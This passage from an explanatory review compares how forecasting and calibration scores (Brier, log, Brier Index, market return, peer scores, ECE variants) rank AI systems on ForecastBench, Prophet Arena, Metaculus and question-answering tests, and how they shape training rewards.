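| One point minus Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

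These results suggest that whether a score is bounded matters less than how much it counts relative to the bonus. The bounded Brier score destroyed accuracy when used alone and seriously damaged it when it counted double, while the unbounded log score did no visible harm at about a fifth of its normal weight. At that weight, giving up increases the expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and a probability floor can remove even that incentive.

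On modified HotpotQA, the double Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This gap may help explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse on HotpotQA, since their reported test questions included all the paragraphs needed for an answer. They also used a larger model.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the Brier reward to several answers, such as three possible diagnoses, each with its own confidence. The model gets a full point for each correct answer, while the Brier penalty is averaged over the answers. The point for a correct answer therefore outweighs the penalty on that answer, so the model keeps its incentive to answer correctly.

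Tan and colleagues also tested whether a reward's shape changes the direction of a model's errors. They designed a series of rewards that all favour honesty and correct answers but differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Models trained on rewards that were lenient towards overconfidence were generally more overconfident than the others, as expected from the weight functions. The pattern held across three small models, with one exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers. The result supports Turtel and colleagues' broader finding that equally proper rewards can produce different forecasters.

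In theory, the reward that penalizes overconfidence most heavily in the series should give a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Yet a model trained with it got 29% of hard DeepMath questions right, compared with 42% for the model rewarded only for right answers. One possible reason is that the expected reward barely rises with the chance of being right when that chance is low. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains only about 0.02 points by trying instead of giving up, half as much as under the Brier version.

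## Live forecasting leaderboards: ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and Metaculus

Three public leaderboards rank AI systems on their forecasts of future events and update the rankings as the outcomes come in. ForecastBench uses an adjusted Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. Prophet Arena publishes a Brier score, an ECE and a betting return for every model, so it is easiest to see there how the choice of measure changes the order.

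### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which poses 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software writes from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Manifold. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

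The human yardstick is a group of superforecasters, people who had proved highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They answered a single set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered other questions, so a plain Brier score would favour whoever had the easier set. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe FRI's remedy, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. On market questions, the measure of difficulty is how badly the market itself did. If p is the forecast, m the market price read as a probability, and y the outcome,

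adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)².

A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed the scores from FRI's public data. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' set that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Suppose an AI system scored 0.075 on other questions, where the market scored 0.070. Its raw score would be better than the superforecasters' because its questions were easier, but its adjusted score of +0.005 would be worse because it lost to the market.

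Dataset questions have no market price. For these, FRI fits a statistical model that treats every score as the sum of the forecaster's ability, the question's difficulty and random error. This works only if the forecasters' question sets overlap, directly or through other forecasters. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them relies on other AI models that shared some questions with each.

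If all forecasters answer the same questions, the adjustment subtracts the same amount from every score, so it cannot change the ranking. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) calls an edge over the market "Brier in disguise" for this reason. If forecasters answer different questions, the adjustment can change the ranking a great deal. FRI ran a simulation in which it knew each forecaster's true ability, and Dominus reports how well several scores recovered the true ranking.

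| Score | Rank correlation with true ability |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier | 0.91 |
| Peer score (the Metaculus method) | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier | 0.64 |

These figures come from the organisation that designed the winning score, and they depend on how it set up the simulation. But we would expect the plain Brier score to do poorly, as it did here, when some forecasters answer harder questions than others.

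The adjustment is also biased. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full score therefore favors forecasters who had hard questions. Correcting for this would change the superforecasters' adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench changed its headline number from the Brier score to the Brier Index:

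Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts Brier scores to a percentage index because few people know what to make of a score like 0.086, the superforecasters' result. That score becomes 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 becomes 67.9%. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and answering 50% every time scores 50%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that doesn't is on the correct side every time but scores only 51%.

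ForecastBench averages the Brier scores and then takes the square root. A lower average Brier score always gives a higher index, so the ranking stays the same, but the distances between systems change. Lowering the Brier score by 0.01 adds about one point to the index when the score is near 0.25, and about 1.7 points when it is near 0.09.

The choice of score also changes the projected date at which AI will match the superforecasters. FRI drew a straight line through the best models' Brier scores over time and projected March 2027. A straight line through the same models' index values gave May 2027. Two models from an earlier version of the leaderboard illustrate the difference. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and had a Brier score of 0.131, GPT-4.5 came out 23 months later and scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. A line through the two models' Brier scores reaches the superforecasters'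 score after another 15 months. On the index, the three scores are 63.8%, 68.2% and 71.5%, and the line takes 17 months. The index gives a later date because a steady fall in the Brier score produces an accelerating rise in the index, and a straight line doesn't include that acceleration.

Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift a modelling artifact and say there is no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other. The two-month shift is also small compared with the projection's 95% interval, which ran from April 2026 to May 2028.

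### Why the index is not a proper score

The original announcement said that the Brier Index was strictly proper because it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score. A reader questioned this in a comment by working out the index for a single question. The square root of (p − y)² is |p − y|, so the index becomes 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which is the linear score and rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute thanked the reader for spotting a "technical error" and withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March, which credited two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti.

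The result therefore depends on whether averaging or taking the square root comes first. Suppose ten events each have a 70% chance and seven of them happen.

| Forecast for every event | Brier score | Index, averaging first | Index for each question, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 54.2% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 45.2% | 70% |

ForecastBench averages scores across questions before calculating the index, so the honest forecaster wins by nine points. If it calculated an index for each question and then averaged them, the forecaster who falsely claimed certainty would win by 12.

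Even when the evaluator averages first, the index rewards some exaggeration if there are few questions. The next table gives the forecast that maximizes the expected index when each event independently has a 70% chance of happening.

| Number of questions | Best forecast to state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |

This is because the square root rewards a lucky run of outcomes more than it penalizes an unlucky one. A forecaster can therefore gain from making the total score more variable, even if this makes the average Brier score slightly worse. With more questions, luck averages out and the incentive fades. In FRI's own calculation for ten questions, the best forecast is also very close to 70%.

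ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds of questions, so the flaw has little practical effect. It would matter if someone used the formula to score a five-question quiz, or as a training reward for one answer at a time.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, about ten months before the projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the results were more consistent with parity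 than with an AI lead.

Eight days later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argued that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed, and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone with little chance to update, although research shows that they do better in teams. An earlier Good Judgment critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, said that about eight people answered each question on average, while even Good Judgment's basic paid work uses 16 or more. These objections still limit what the result means, because matching the median of a few superforecasters working under time pressure in 2024 is easier than matching a practised team.

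Good Judgment also suspected that the leading systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench gives systems on its main leaderboard the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due, and some models do copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus tested how far copying could get a system on market questions, using the leaderboard of 11 August 2026.

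| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Copying the market price on the due date | 72.3% |
| Copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9% |

Copying the price cannot fully explain Cassi's score, because copying even the most recent price would have scored about four points lower. It could explain much of the performance lower on the leaderboard, where three quarters of all systems scored no better than a copy of the price in the prompt. FRI's own test models scored about 52% without the price and 68% with it. The superforecasters had also seen the older price, and they sometimes mention it in their written explanations.

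Comparing the published numbers across dates can also mislead. ForecastBench turns an adjusted score back into an index by adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions and then taking the square root. That average rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

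In April, the best AI system had an index of 75.8% on market questions, and in August Cassi's system had 76.6%. The real improvement was nearly five points, because the April system would have scored only about 71.8% with August's average difficulty. Good Judgment converted the April scores back to Brier scores and said that the AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, it would be about a third larger. The order of the forecasters is the same whichever average difficulty the benchmark adds.

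FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December, so the August standing remains the latest comparison. In that standing, Cassi's system is one point ahead on market questions.

The choice between the Brier and log scores could matter here because superforecasters sometimes state complete certainty. Good Judgment praises them for staying at 100% before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, when the market's probability was in the low 90s. On that question, a forecast of 100% scored better than one of 92% by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.083 on the log score. If the Fed had not cut rates, the 100% forecast would have scored worse by 0.15 on the Brier score and by an infinite amount on the log score, unless a minimum probability capped the penalty. A ForecastBench ranking by log score could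 therefore depend heavily on how often each side was wrong when it was certain.

### Three rankings in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena draws its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 models and model variants that were given the same news summaries and market prices, so the comparison covers only how they used that information. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. These events contain 72,136 yes/no questions, since one event can have many, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

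Each model has three scores. The Brier score averages the squared errors within each event and then across events. The ECE uses ten bins. The market return comes from a simulated bet of $1 on every question. If the model's probability p is at least as high as the price q, the program buys Yes contracts, and otherwise it buys No contracts. It then receives

1/q dollars if it bought Yes and the event happened,

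1/(1 − q) dollars if it bought No and the event didn't happen,

and nothing if it was wrong. An average return above 1 is a profit.

A different model won on each measure. The table shows the winners and the models whose ranks moved most. The ranks leave out the market, which Yang and colleagues include as a 24th forecaster.

| Model | Brier (rank) | ECE (rank) | Return (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
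| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.188 (3) | 0.036 (2) | 0.869 (18) |
| o3 | 0.188 (4) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (5) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 (20) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.189 (6) | 0.046 (7) | 0.869 (19) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (9) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (10) | 0.041 (3) | 0.909 (7) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (15) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |
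| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 (16) | 0.061 (15) | 0.963 (4) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 (22) | 0.118 (22) | 0.898 (10) |

Switching from the Brier score to market return drops Grok-4 and the minimal version of GPT-5 by 15 places each and lifts GPT-4o by 13. Switching from the Brier score to ECE moves Claude Sonnet 4 the most, up seven places.

Across all 23 models, the rank correlations are as follows.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
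|---|---|
| Brier and ECE | 0.88 |
| ECE and market return | 0.24 |
| Brier and market return | 0.15 |

The high correlation between the Brier score and ECE is partly due to a few weak models that did badly on both. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came last on each, with a Brier score of 0.303 and an ECE of 0.165. Among the ten models with the best Brier scores, the correlation falls to 0.45, so ECE is only a rough guide to how the leading models rank on Brier score.

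The market shows the same split between accuracy and calibration. Only two models had a better Brier score than the market's 0.187, but 18 had a better ECE than its 0.069. Part of this difference could come from weighting. The Brier score gives every event equal weight, while the ECE formula gives every yes/no question equal weight, so an event with 50 questions counts 50 times as much towards ECE as an event with one. If the weighting were the same, the results would mean that the market was better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

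The ranking by Brier score is fairly robust to the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues checked five of the models on smaller sets in which sport made up a half or a quarter of the events, and their order did not change.

### Why a worse forecast can earn more

Market return depends only on which side of the market price a forecast falls, not on how far it is from the true probability. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance and the market price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%.

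| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | No | $0.80 |
| 90% | 0.3300 | Yes | $1.20 |

The 45% forecast is closer to the true probability of 60% and has the better Brier score, but a bet based on it loses money because the forecast is below the market price and the true probability is above it. The 90% forecast is far too confident, yet a bet based on it earns as much as one based on a perfect forecast of 60%.

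The bet's weight function puts all its weight on a single threshold, the market price. Honest reporting gives the best expected return, so the measure is proper, but any other forecast on the same side of the price has the same expected return. The measure is similar to plain accuracy, but its threshold is the market price instead of 50%.

The price also determines how much a bet matters. If the true chance is π, choosing the right side instead of the wrong one raises the expected return by

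|π − q| / [q(1 − q)].

The difference is 0.40 when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, and 0.51 when the price is two cents and the true chance is 3%. An error of one percentage point in the market's price for a long shot can therefore matter more than an error of ten points near 50 cents. The Brier score, by contrast, gives little weight to small differences between small probabilities.

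Long shots also make the returns noisy, because a $1 bet at two cents pays $50 if it wins. Claude Opus 4.1's return of 0.982 has a 95% interval of ±0.093, which contains the returns of half the other models. Some of the disagreement between the Brier and return rankings is therefore luck, and the correlation might rise above 0.15 with more events.

Yang and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance that divides average profit by its variability. The order changes again, with Claude Opus 4.1 dropping from first to 14th and Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 16th to third. But the ratio is a poor guide when models lose money, as all 23 did. Dividing a loss by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so if two models lose the same amount on average, the one with more variable results ranks higher.

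Yang and colleagues give a second example, meant to show that good calibration can be worth more than a good Brier score. A contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is wrong 1% of the time. Another is perfectly calibrated but vaguer, saying 67% three times out of four and 0% otherwise. The first has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.167. A Kelly bettor, who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, would still prefer the second, because following the first means staking everything each time and eventually losing it all.

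The log score explains this result better than calibration does. The certain forecaster's log score is infinitely bad, while its ECE is only 0.01. A forecaster who said 50% every time would also be perfectly calibrated here, but the Kelly bettor would gain nothing from following it. If the first forecaster said 99% instead of 100% and 1% instead of 0%, it would be by far the more useful of the two.

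Prophet Arena's developers could test the log score on their real data, because their software can rank forecasters by the Brier, log or spherical score, according to AI Prophet's *src.pm_rank.model.scoring_rule*. Of these three, Yang and colleagues' full table of results includes only the Brier score. The software's default probability floor for the log score is 0.01, ten times as high as Forecast-Dojo's. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% would therefore score the same, which could matter on questions with dozens of unlikely outcomes.

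In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a company founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander expects AI to make "crazy profits" on such markets when it overtakes human forecasters. A long record of profits is good evidence that a system can find mispriced contracts, but much weaker evidence that events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. People whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

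### Metaculus and the log score

Metaculus, a forecasting website, bases all its scores on the log score. It says it chose this rule because it aims to forecast rare events with large consequences, and the log score distinguishes small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. It limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Metaculus tournaments mainly use the peer score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines this as the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100.

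| Forecast | Log score | Average log score of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.105 | −0.636 | +53.1 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −0.511 | +15.4 |
| 40% | −0.916 | −0.231 | −68.5 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. With n forecasters, each one's peer score equals

100 × n/(n − 1) × (own log score − average log score of all n).

If everybody answers every question, the peer score ranks people exactly as the ordinary log score would. Like ForecastBench's adjustment, the comparison with others affects the ranking only when people answer different questions. It then compensates for difficulty, because everyone tends to score badly on a hard question, but it also makes a forecaster's score depend on who else answered.

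Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their peer scores, and a skipped question counts as zero. An average Brier score, by contrast, ignores how many questions someone answered. In ordinary tournaments, Metaculus also averages each score over the time the question was open, which rewards early forecasts. Its tournaments for AI systems use "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set time.

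Metaculus's prize formula has a small flaw of the same kind as the Brier Index's. It pays people in proportion to the square of their total peer score, or nothing if the total is negative. Squaring rewards variable totals, so a forecaster can gain from taking risks. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

### Bots against professional forecasters

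Metaculus also runs tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros). The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the results.

Metaculus compared the ten best bots with the Pros by combining each group's forecasts and calculating a head-to-head score. This score is the peer score for two competitors, which is 100 times the difference between their log scores. The bot team averaged −1.25 points per question, up from −20.03 a year earlier. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only −0.26 in the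 summer tournament, which is too small to show that either side was better.

In the spring results, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the averages were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Every strictly proper rule gives the same winner on a yes/no question, so switching to the Brier score wouldn't change who won those questions. It would change the margins, which could change the overall result.

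Two invented disagreements show how much the margins can change.

| Forecasts for an event that happens | Margin in head-to-head points | Margin in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% against 0.5% | 139 | 0.03 |
| 60% against 40% | 41 | 0.20 |

The log score gives the disagreement over the unlikely event more than three times as much weight as the other, while the Brier score gives it about one seventh as much. A Brier ranking would have favoured the Pros more if the bots' large wins came from surprises like the one in the first row, but it might not have if they came from disagreements nearer 50%. The published summary of the margins isn't detailed enough to tell which was the case.

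Changing to the Brier score could also change what the tournament tests, by removing questions with numerical answers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The ordinary Brier score cannot be used for those. The bots beat the Pros by an average of 3.47 points on the 21 numerical questions, but did worse on the 63 yes/no questions (−2.51) and the nine multiple-choice ones (−5.02). Leaving out the numerical questions would widen the Pros' average lead to about 2.8 points even under the log score, though Metaculus warns against relying on such small groups of questions.

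Individual forecasters rank differently depending on whether their scores are summed or averaged. By total peer score, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on the 99 shared questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th with a total of 1,644 because it had answered only 71 of them. Its average of 23.2 per question was higher than that of six Pros, so at most four Pros would have beaten every bot in a ranking by average. Metaculus prefers the sum because a high average on few questions may be luck, and Preseen-Chestnut's average had a wide 95% interval, from 11 to 35.

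ForecastBench and Metaculus give different impressions of how bots compare with skilled human forecasters. A Cassi bot leads the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, while an entry named "cassi" came sixth among the bots in Metaculus's spring tournament and behind all ten Pros on the shared questions. The difference is hard to explain because the sites use different scoring rules, questions, dates and human opponents, and give bots different access to market prices. Metaculus does not appear to have published these rankings under the Brier score, and ForecastBench has no log-score ranking beside its Brier Index. Scoring each site's existing forecasts under both rules would show how much of the difference comes from the rules alone.

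## Calibration-error measures on question-answering tests

A question-answering test comes with an answer key, so evaluators can check a model's confidence in its answers immediately instead of waiting for events to happen, as they must with a forecasting leaderboard. Researchers studying calibration on these tests commonly report accuracy and a calibration error, often without a Brier or log score.

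Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), developed with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure for each question, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks whether the answer matches the official one. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also lists their calibration error. This measure differs from the ECE defined at the start, and the two can rank models differently.

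### Four calibration errors

All the common measures start from the gap between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, but they combine these gaps differently.

ECE averages the gaps, ignoring their signs. The version in Humanity's Last Exam is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √[Σ (nₖ/N)(p̄ₖ − oₖ)²].

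Root-mean-square calibration error is never smaller than ECE when both use the same bins, and a few large gaps between confidence and accuracy raise it more than they raise ECE. Its square is Murphy's reliability term, calculated from bin averages. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, however few answers the bin holds.

Smooth calibration error uses no bins. One standard definition multiplies each answer's error, y − p, by a weight w(p), averages the results, and takes the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can produce. The weights must stay between −1 and 1 and change only gradually with p, which prevents the sudden jumps that bin edges cause. Suppose a model gives 69.9% confidence on half its answers, all of which are right, and 70.1% on the other half, of which 40% are right. With ten bins, the two halves fall on either side of an edge, and the ECE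 is 0.30. If the confidences were 70.1% and 70.3% instead, both halves would share a bin and the ECE would be almost zero. The smooth error is close to zero in both cases because the weights for such similar confidences must be nearly equal.

In the next table, Model A gives 100 answers. Its confidence is 95% on 50 of them, of which 45 are right; 75% on 40, of which 26 are right; and 55% on ten, of which two are right. Model B is overconfident by 12 percentage points at every confidence level.

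| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| RMS calibration error | 0.13 | 0.12 | B |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.35 | 0.12 | B |

Model A falls behind on the last two measures because it did poorly on just ten answers. The maximum error is the least stable of the four measures, since one more right answer among those ten would lower it from 0.35 to 0.25.

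A measure's name doesn't always identify its formula. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) define an RMS version of calibration error with equal numbers of answers in each bin, then call it "ECE" for the rest of the paper.

### How the bins change the result

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model C's confidence is 65% on each of 50 questions, of which it gets 40 right, and 75% on each of the other 50, of which it gets 30 right. Model D's confidence is 67% on each of 50 questions, of which it gets 32 right, and 79% on each of the other 50, of which it gets 38 right.

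| Bins of equal width | ECE of Model C | ECE of Model D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.15 | 0.03 | D |
| Five | 0 | 0.03 | C |

All the confidences fall between 60% and 80%, so with five bins they share one bin. Model C's average confidence is 70% and it is right 70% of the time, so its measured calibration error is zero, even though it is less accurate when it is more confident. With ten bins, the measured error is no longer zero. Model D has a better Brier score, which doesn't use bins, than Model C (0.207 versus 0.223, where lower is better).

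The ECE also depends on the type of bin. Equal-width bins can put nearly all of a confident model's answers in the top bin. Suppose a model assigns 91% confidence to 500 answers and gets 96% of them right, then assigns 99% confidence to another 500 and gets 94% right. Both groups fall in the bin from 90% to 100%, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Equal-count bins sort the answers by confidence and put the same number in each bin, so they separate the two groups and give an ECE of about 0.05.

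The scoring code for Humanity's Last Exam sorts answers by confidence and groups them into equal-count bins of about 100 answers each, which makes about 25 bins for the full test. Typedbench uses 15 equal-width bins, and many other evaluations use ten. Calibration errors from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Lavi and colleagues also describe a circular use of bins. Some methods correct a model's confidence by setting a new value for each bin. An evaluator who then measures ECE with the same bins is grading the method on the quantity it adjusted, so it may look better than a method that improved the probabilities in another way.

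### Why a perfectly calibrated model doesn't score zero

Narrow bins reveal errors that average out in wide bins, but they also hold fewer answers. A model that assigns 70% confidence to ten answers, each with a 70% chance of being correct, will often get six or eight right instead of seven. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so these chance differences add up across bins instead of cancelling.

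If each answer in a bin of n has outcome variance v, the average size of the chance gap is roughly

√(2v / πn).

If each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the variance v is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A perfectly calibrated model then has an expected ECE of about 0.12 with ten answers in each of ten bins, and about 0.04 with a hundred in each. On a fixed test of 1,000 questions, the expected ECE rises from 0.026 with five bins to 0.082 with fifty.

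This bias can also distort a ranking, because its size depends on how a model's confidence is distributed. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 1,000 questions. One assigns 95% confidence to every answer, so all its answers share one large bin and its expected ECE is about 0.006. The other's confidence varies with its chance of being right, which spreads its answers evenly over ten smaller bins, so its expected ECE is about five times higher, at 0.03.

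In Typedbench, Sharma and colleagues estimate the bias separately for each model. They keep the model's confidences but replace the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer given at 80% confidence counts as right with probability 0.8. The random outcomes match the confidences by design, so any ECE they produce is due to chance. The average over 200 such draws is the "null" ECE. Dividing the model's real ECE by the null ECE gives a ratio that averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance.

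Almost every combination of model and question type in Typedbench had an ECE above its null value, often several times above. Jev, a commercial model, was underconfident on every question type in the main calibration test, but its confidence scores ranked its right answers above its wrong ones at least as well as any other model's did.

The ratio grows with the size of the test, so it has to be read together with the ECE. A model that is overconfident by five points in each of ten bins would have a ratio of about 1.5 on 1,000 questions and 4.3 on 10,000, although its calibration is the same. A high ratio means that the miscalibration is unlikely to be due to chance, but the miscalibration may still be small.

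The upward bias from chance hardly matters at the error levels seen on Humanity's Last Exam. With 100 answers per bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an RMS error of about 4.6 points. But the squares of the chance and real gaps add, so a real gap of 50 points would be measured as only 50.2.

### Where ECE and the Brier score disagree

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on multiple-choice questions translated into many languages. It measured confidence as the internal probability a model gave to its chosen option. Meta's Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in 14 other languages. Its Brier scores were much closer, at 0.176 in English and 0.230 in the other languages.

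The sharpest disagreement between ECE and Brier score was on Chinese, where Llama 3 had its worst ECE, 0.419, but its Brier score of 0.196 was the second best outside English. These figures are inconsistent. The model got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, so Murphy's uncertainty term is 0.178. An ECE of 0.419 implies a reliability term of at least 0.176, and an AUC of 0.506 implies almost no resolution. The Brier score should therefore have been about 0.35. The two columns were probably calculated from different probabilities, and Llama 3's figures for Arabic and Korean have the same problem.

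The results for Aya, a model designed for many languages, are consistent and show a real reversal.

| Aya | French | Yoruba | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.4% | 26.4% | French |
| AUC | 0.707 | 0.607 | French |
| ECE | 0.238 | 0.301 | French |
| Brier score | 0.327 | 0.286 | Yoruba |
| Uncertainty, from accuracy | 0.249 | 0.194 | |
| Brier score minus uncertainty | 0.078 | 0.091 | French |

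Aya did better in French than in Yoruba on every measure except the Brier score. It got so few Yoruba questions right that the score's uncertainty term was smaller in Yoruba. Without that term, its Brier score is also better in French.

The same thing happens across all 15 languages. The rank correlation between Aya's ECE and its Brier score is 0.67. Subtracting each language's uncertainty from its Brier score raises the correlation to 0.90. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in accuracy. This also helps explain why ECE and the Brier score agreed fairly well in Prophet Arena, where all the models forecast the same events.

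Differences in resolution can also make the measures disagree. Lavi and colleagues argue that ECE with fixed bins can rank a model lower after its probabilities improve. For example, if a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer when its true accuracy is 60% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, its ECE is zero in the long run and its Brier score is 0.21. If it learns to distinguish the two halves and assigns them 65% and 85%, its ECE worsens to 0.05, while its Brier score improves to 0.2025. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, adjusting confidence separately for clusters of similar cases generally matched or improved on the log loss and Brier scores of standard corrections.

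*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) reports a simulation in which the inputs revealed little about the outcome. ECE ordered models correctly only 40% of the time, worse than chance. The right answer for each case was a probability, like a radiologist's 70% confidence that a tumour is malignant, but to calculate ECE, the evaluator has to turn that probability into a yes or no. If every true chance is 70% and the evaluator rounds each one up to "yes", a model that correctly gives 70% has an ECE of 0.30, and an overconfident one that gives 95% has an ECE of 0.05.

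Rounding the labels would distort the Brier score too, giving the overconfident model a better score (0.0025) than the honest one (0.09). Leznik also argues that ECE penalizes a correct forecast of 51% by about half a point whatever the outcome. That would be true if each bin held one answer, but when a bin holds many, ECE averages the outcomes before comparing them with the forecasts, so the penalty largely disappears. Leznik accepts that ECE is suitable when the outcomes really are yes or no, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to tests with an answer key.

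### The case against ECE, and a reply

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that researchers should stop using calibration errors to judge models. Pairing ECE with accuracy doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because one model may have a lower ECE while another has a higher accuracy, leaving it unclear which to use. Evaluators can settle the choice with a proper score that suits the task.

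Ferrer and Ramos support this with simulated classifiers. One was perfectly calibrated but worked from noisier data. The other had cleaner data, but they made it overconfident by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The two tied on log loss, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score, so someone choosing by Brier score would have no reason to prefer the calibrated one.

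One technical objection to expected calibration error (ECE) concerns its bins. Calculating ECE amounts to correcting the model's confidence, by replacing each value with the success rate in its bin, and measuring the size of the correction. Researchers fit that correction to the same answers they are grading, so it partly reflects chance, which makes the ECE too high. The ECE can instead be too low if the bins are a poor way to correct a particular model.

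Ferrer and Ramos also show that the absolute gap doesn't correspond to any proper score. Suppose a model gets 90%, 90% and 30% of the questions right in three groups of equal size. If it has to state one confidence for all three, it should state the average, 70%. But the success rates are on average 27 percentage points away from 70% and only 20 points away from 90%, because the average absolute distance is smallest at the median rather than the mean. The average squared distance is smallest at the mean, so the objection doesn't apply to the RMS version in Humanity's Last Exam.

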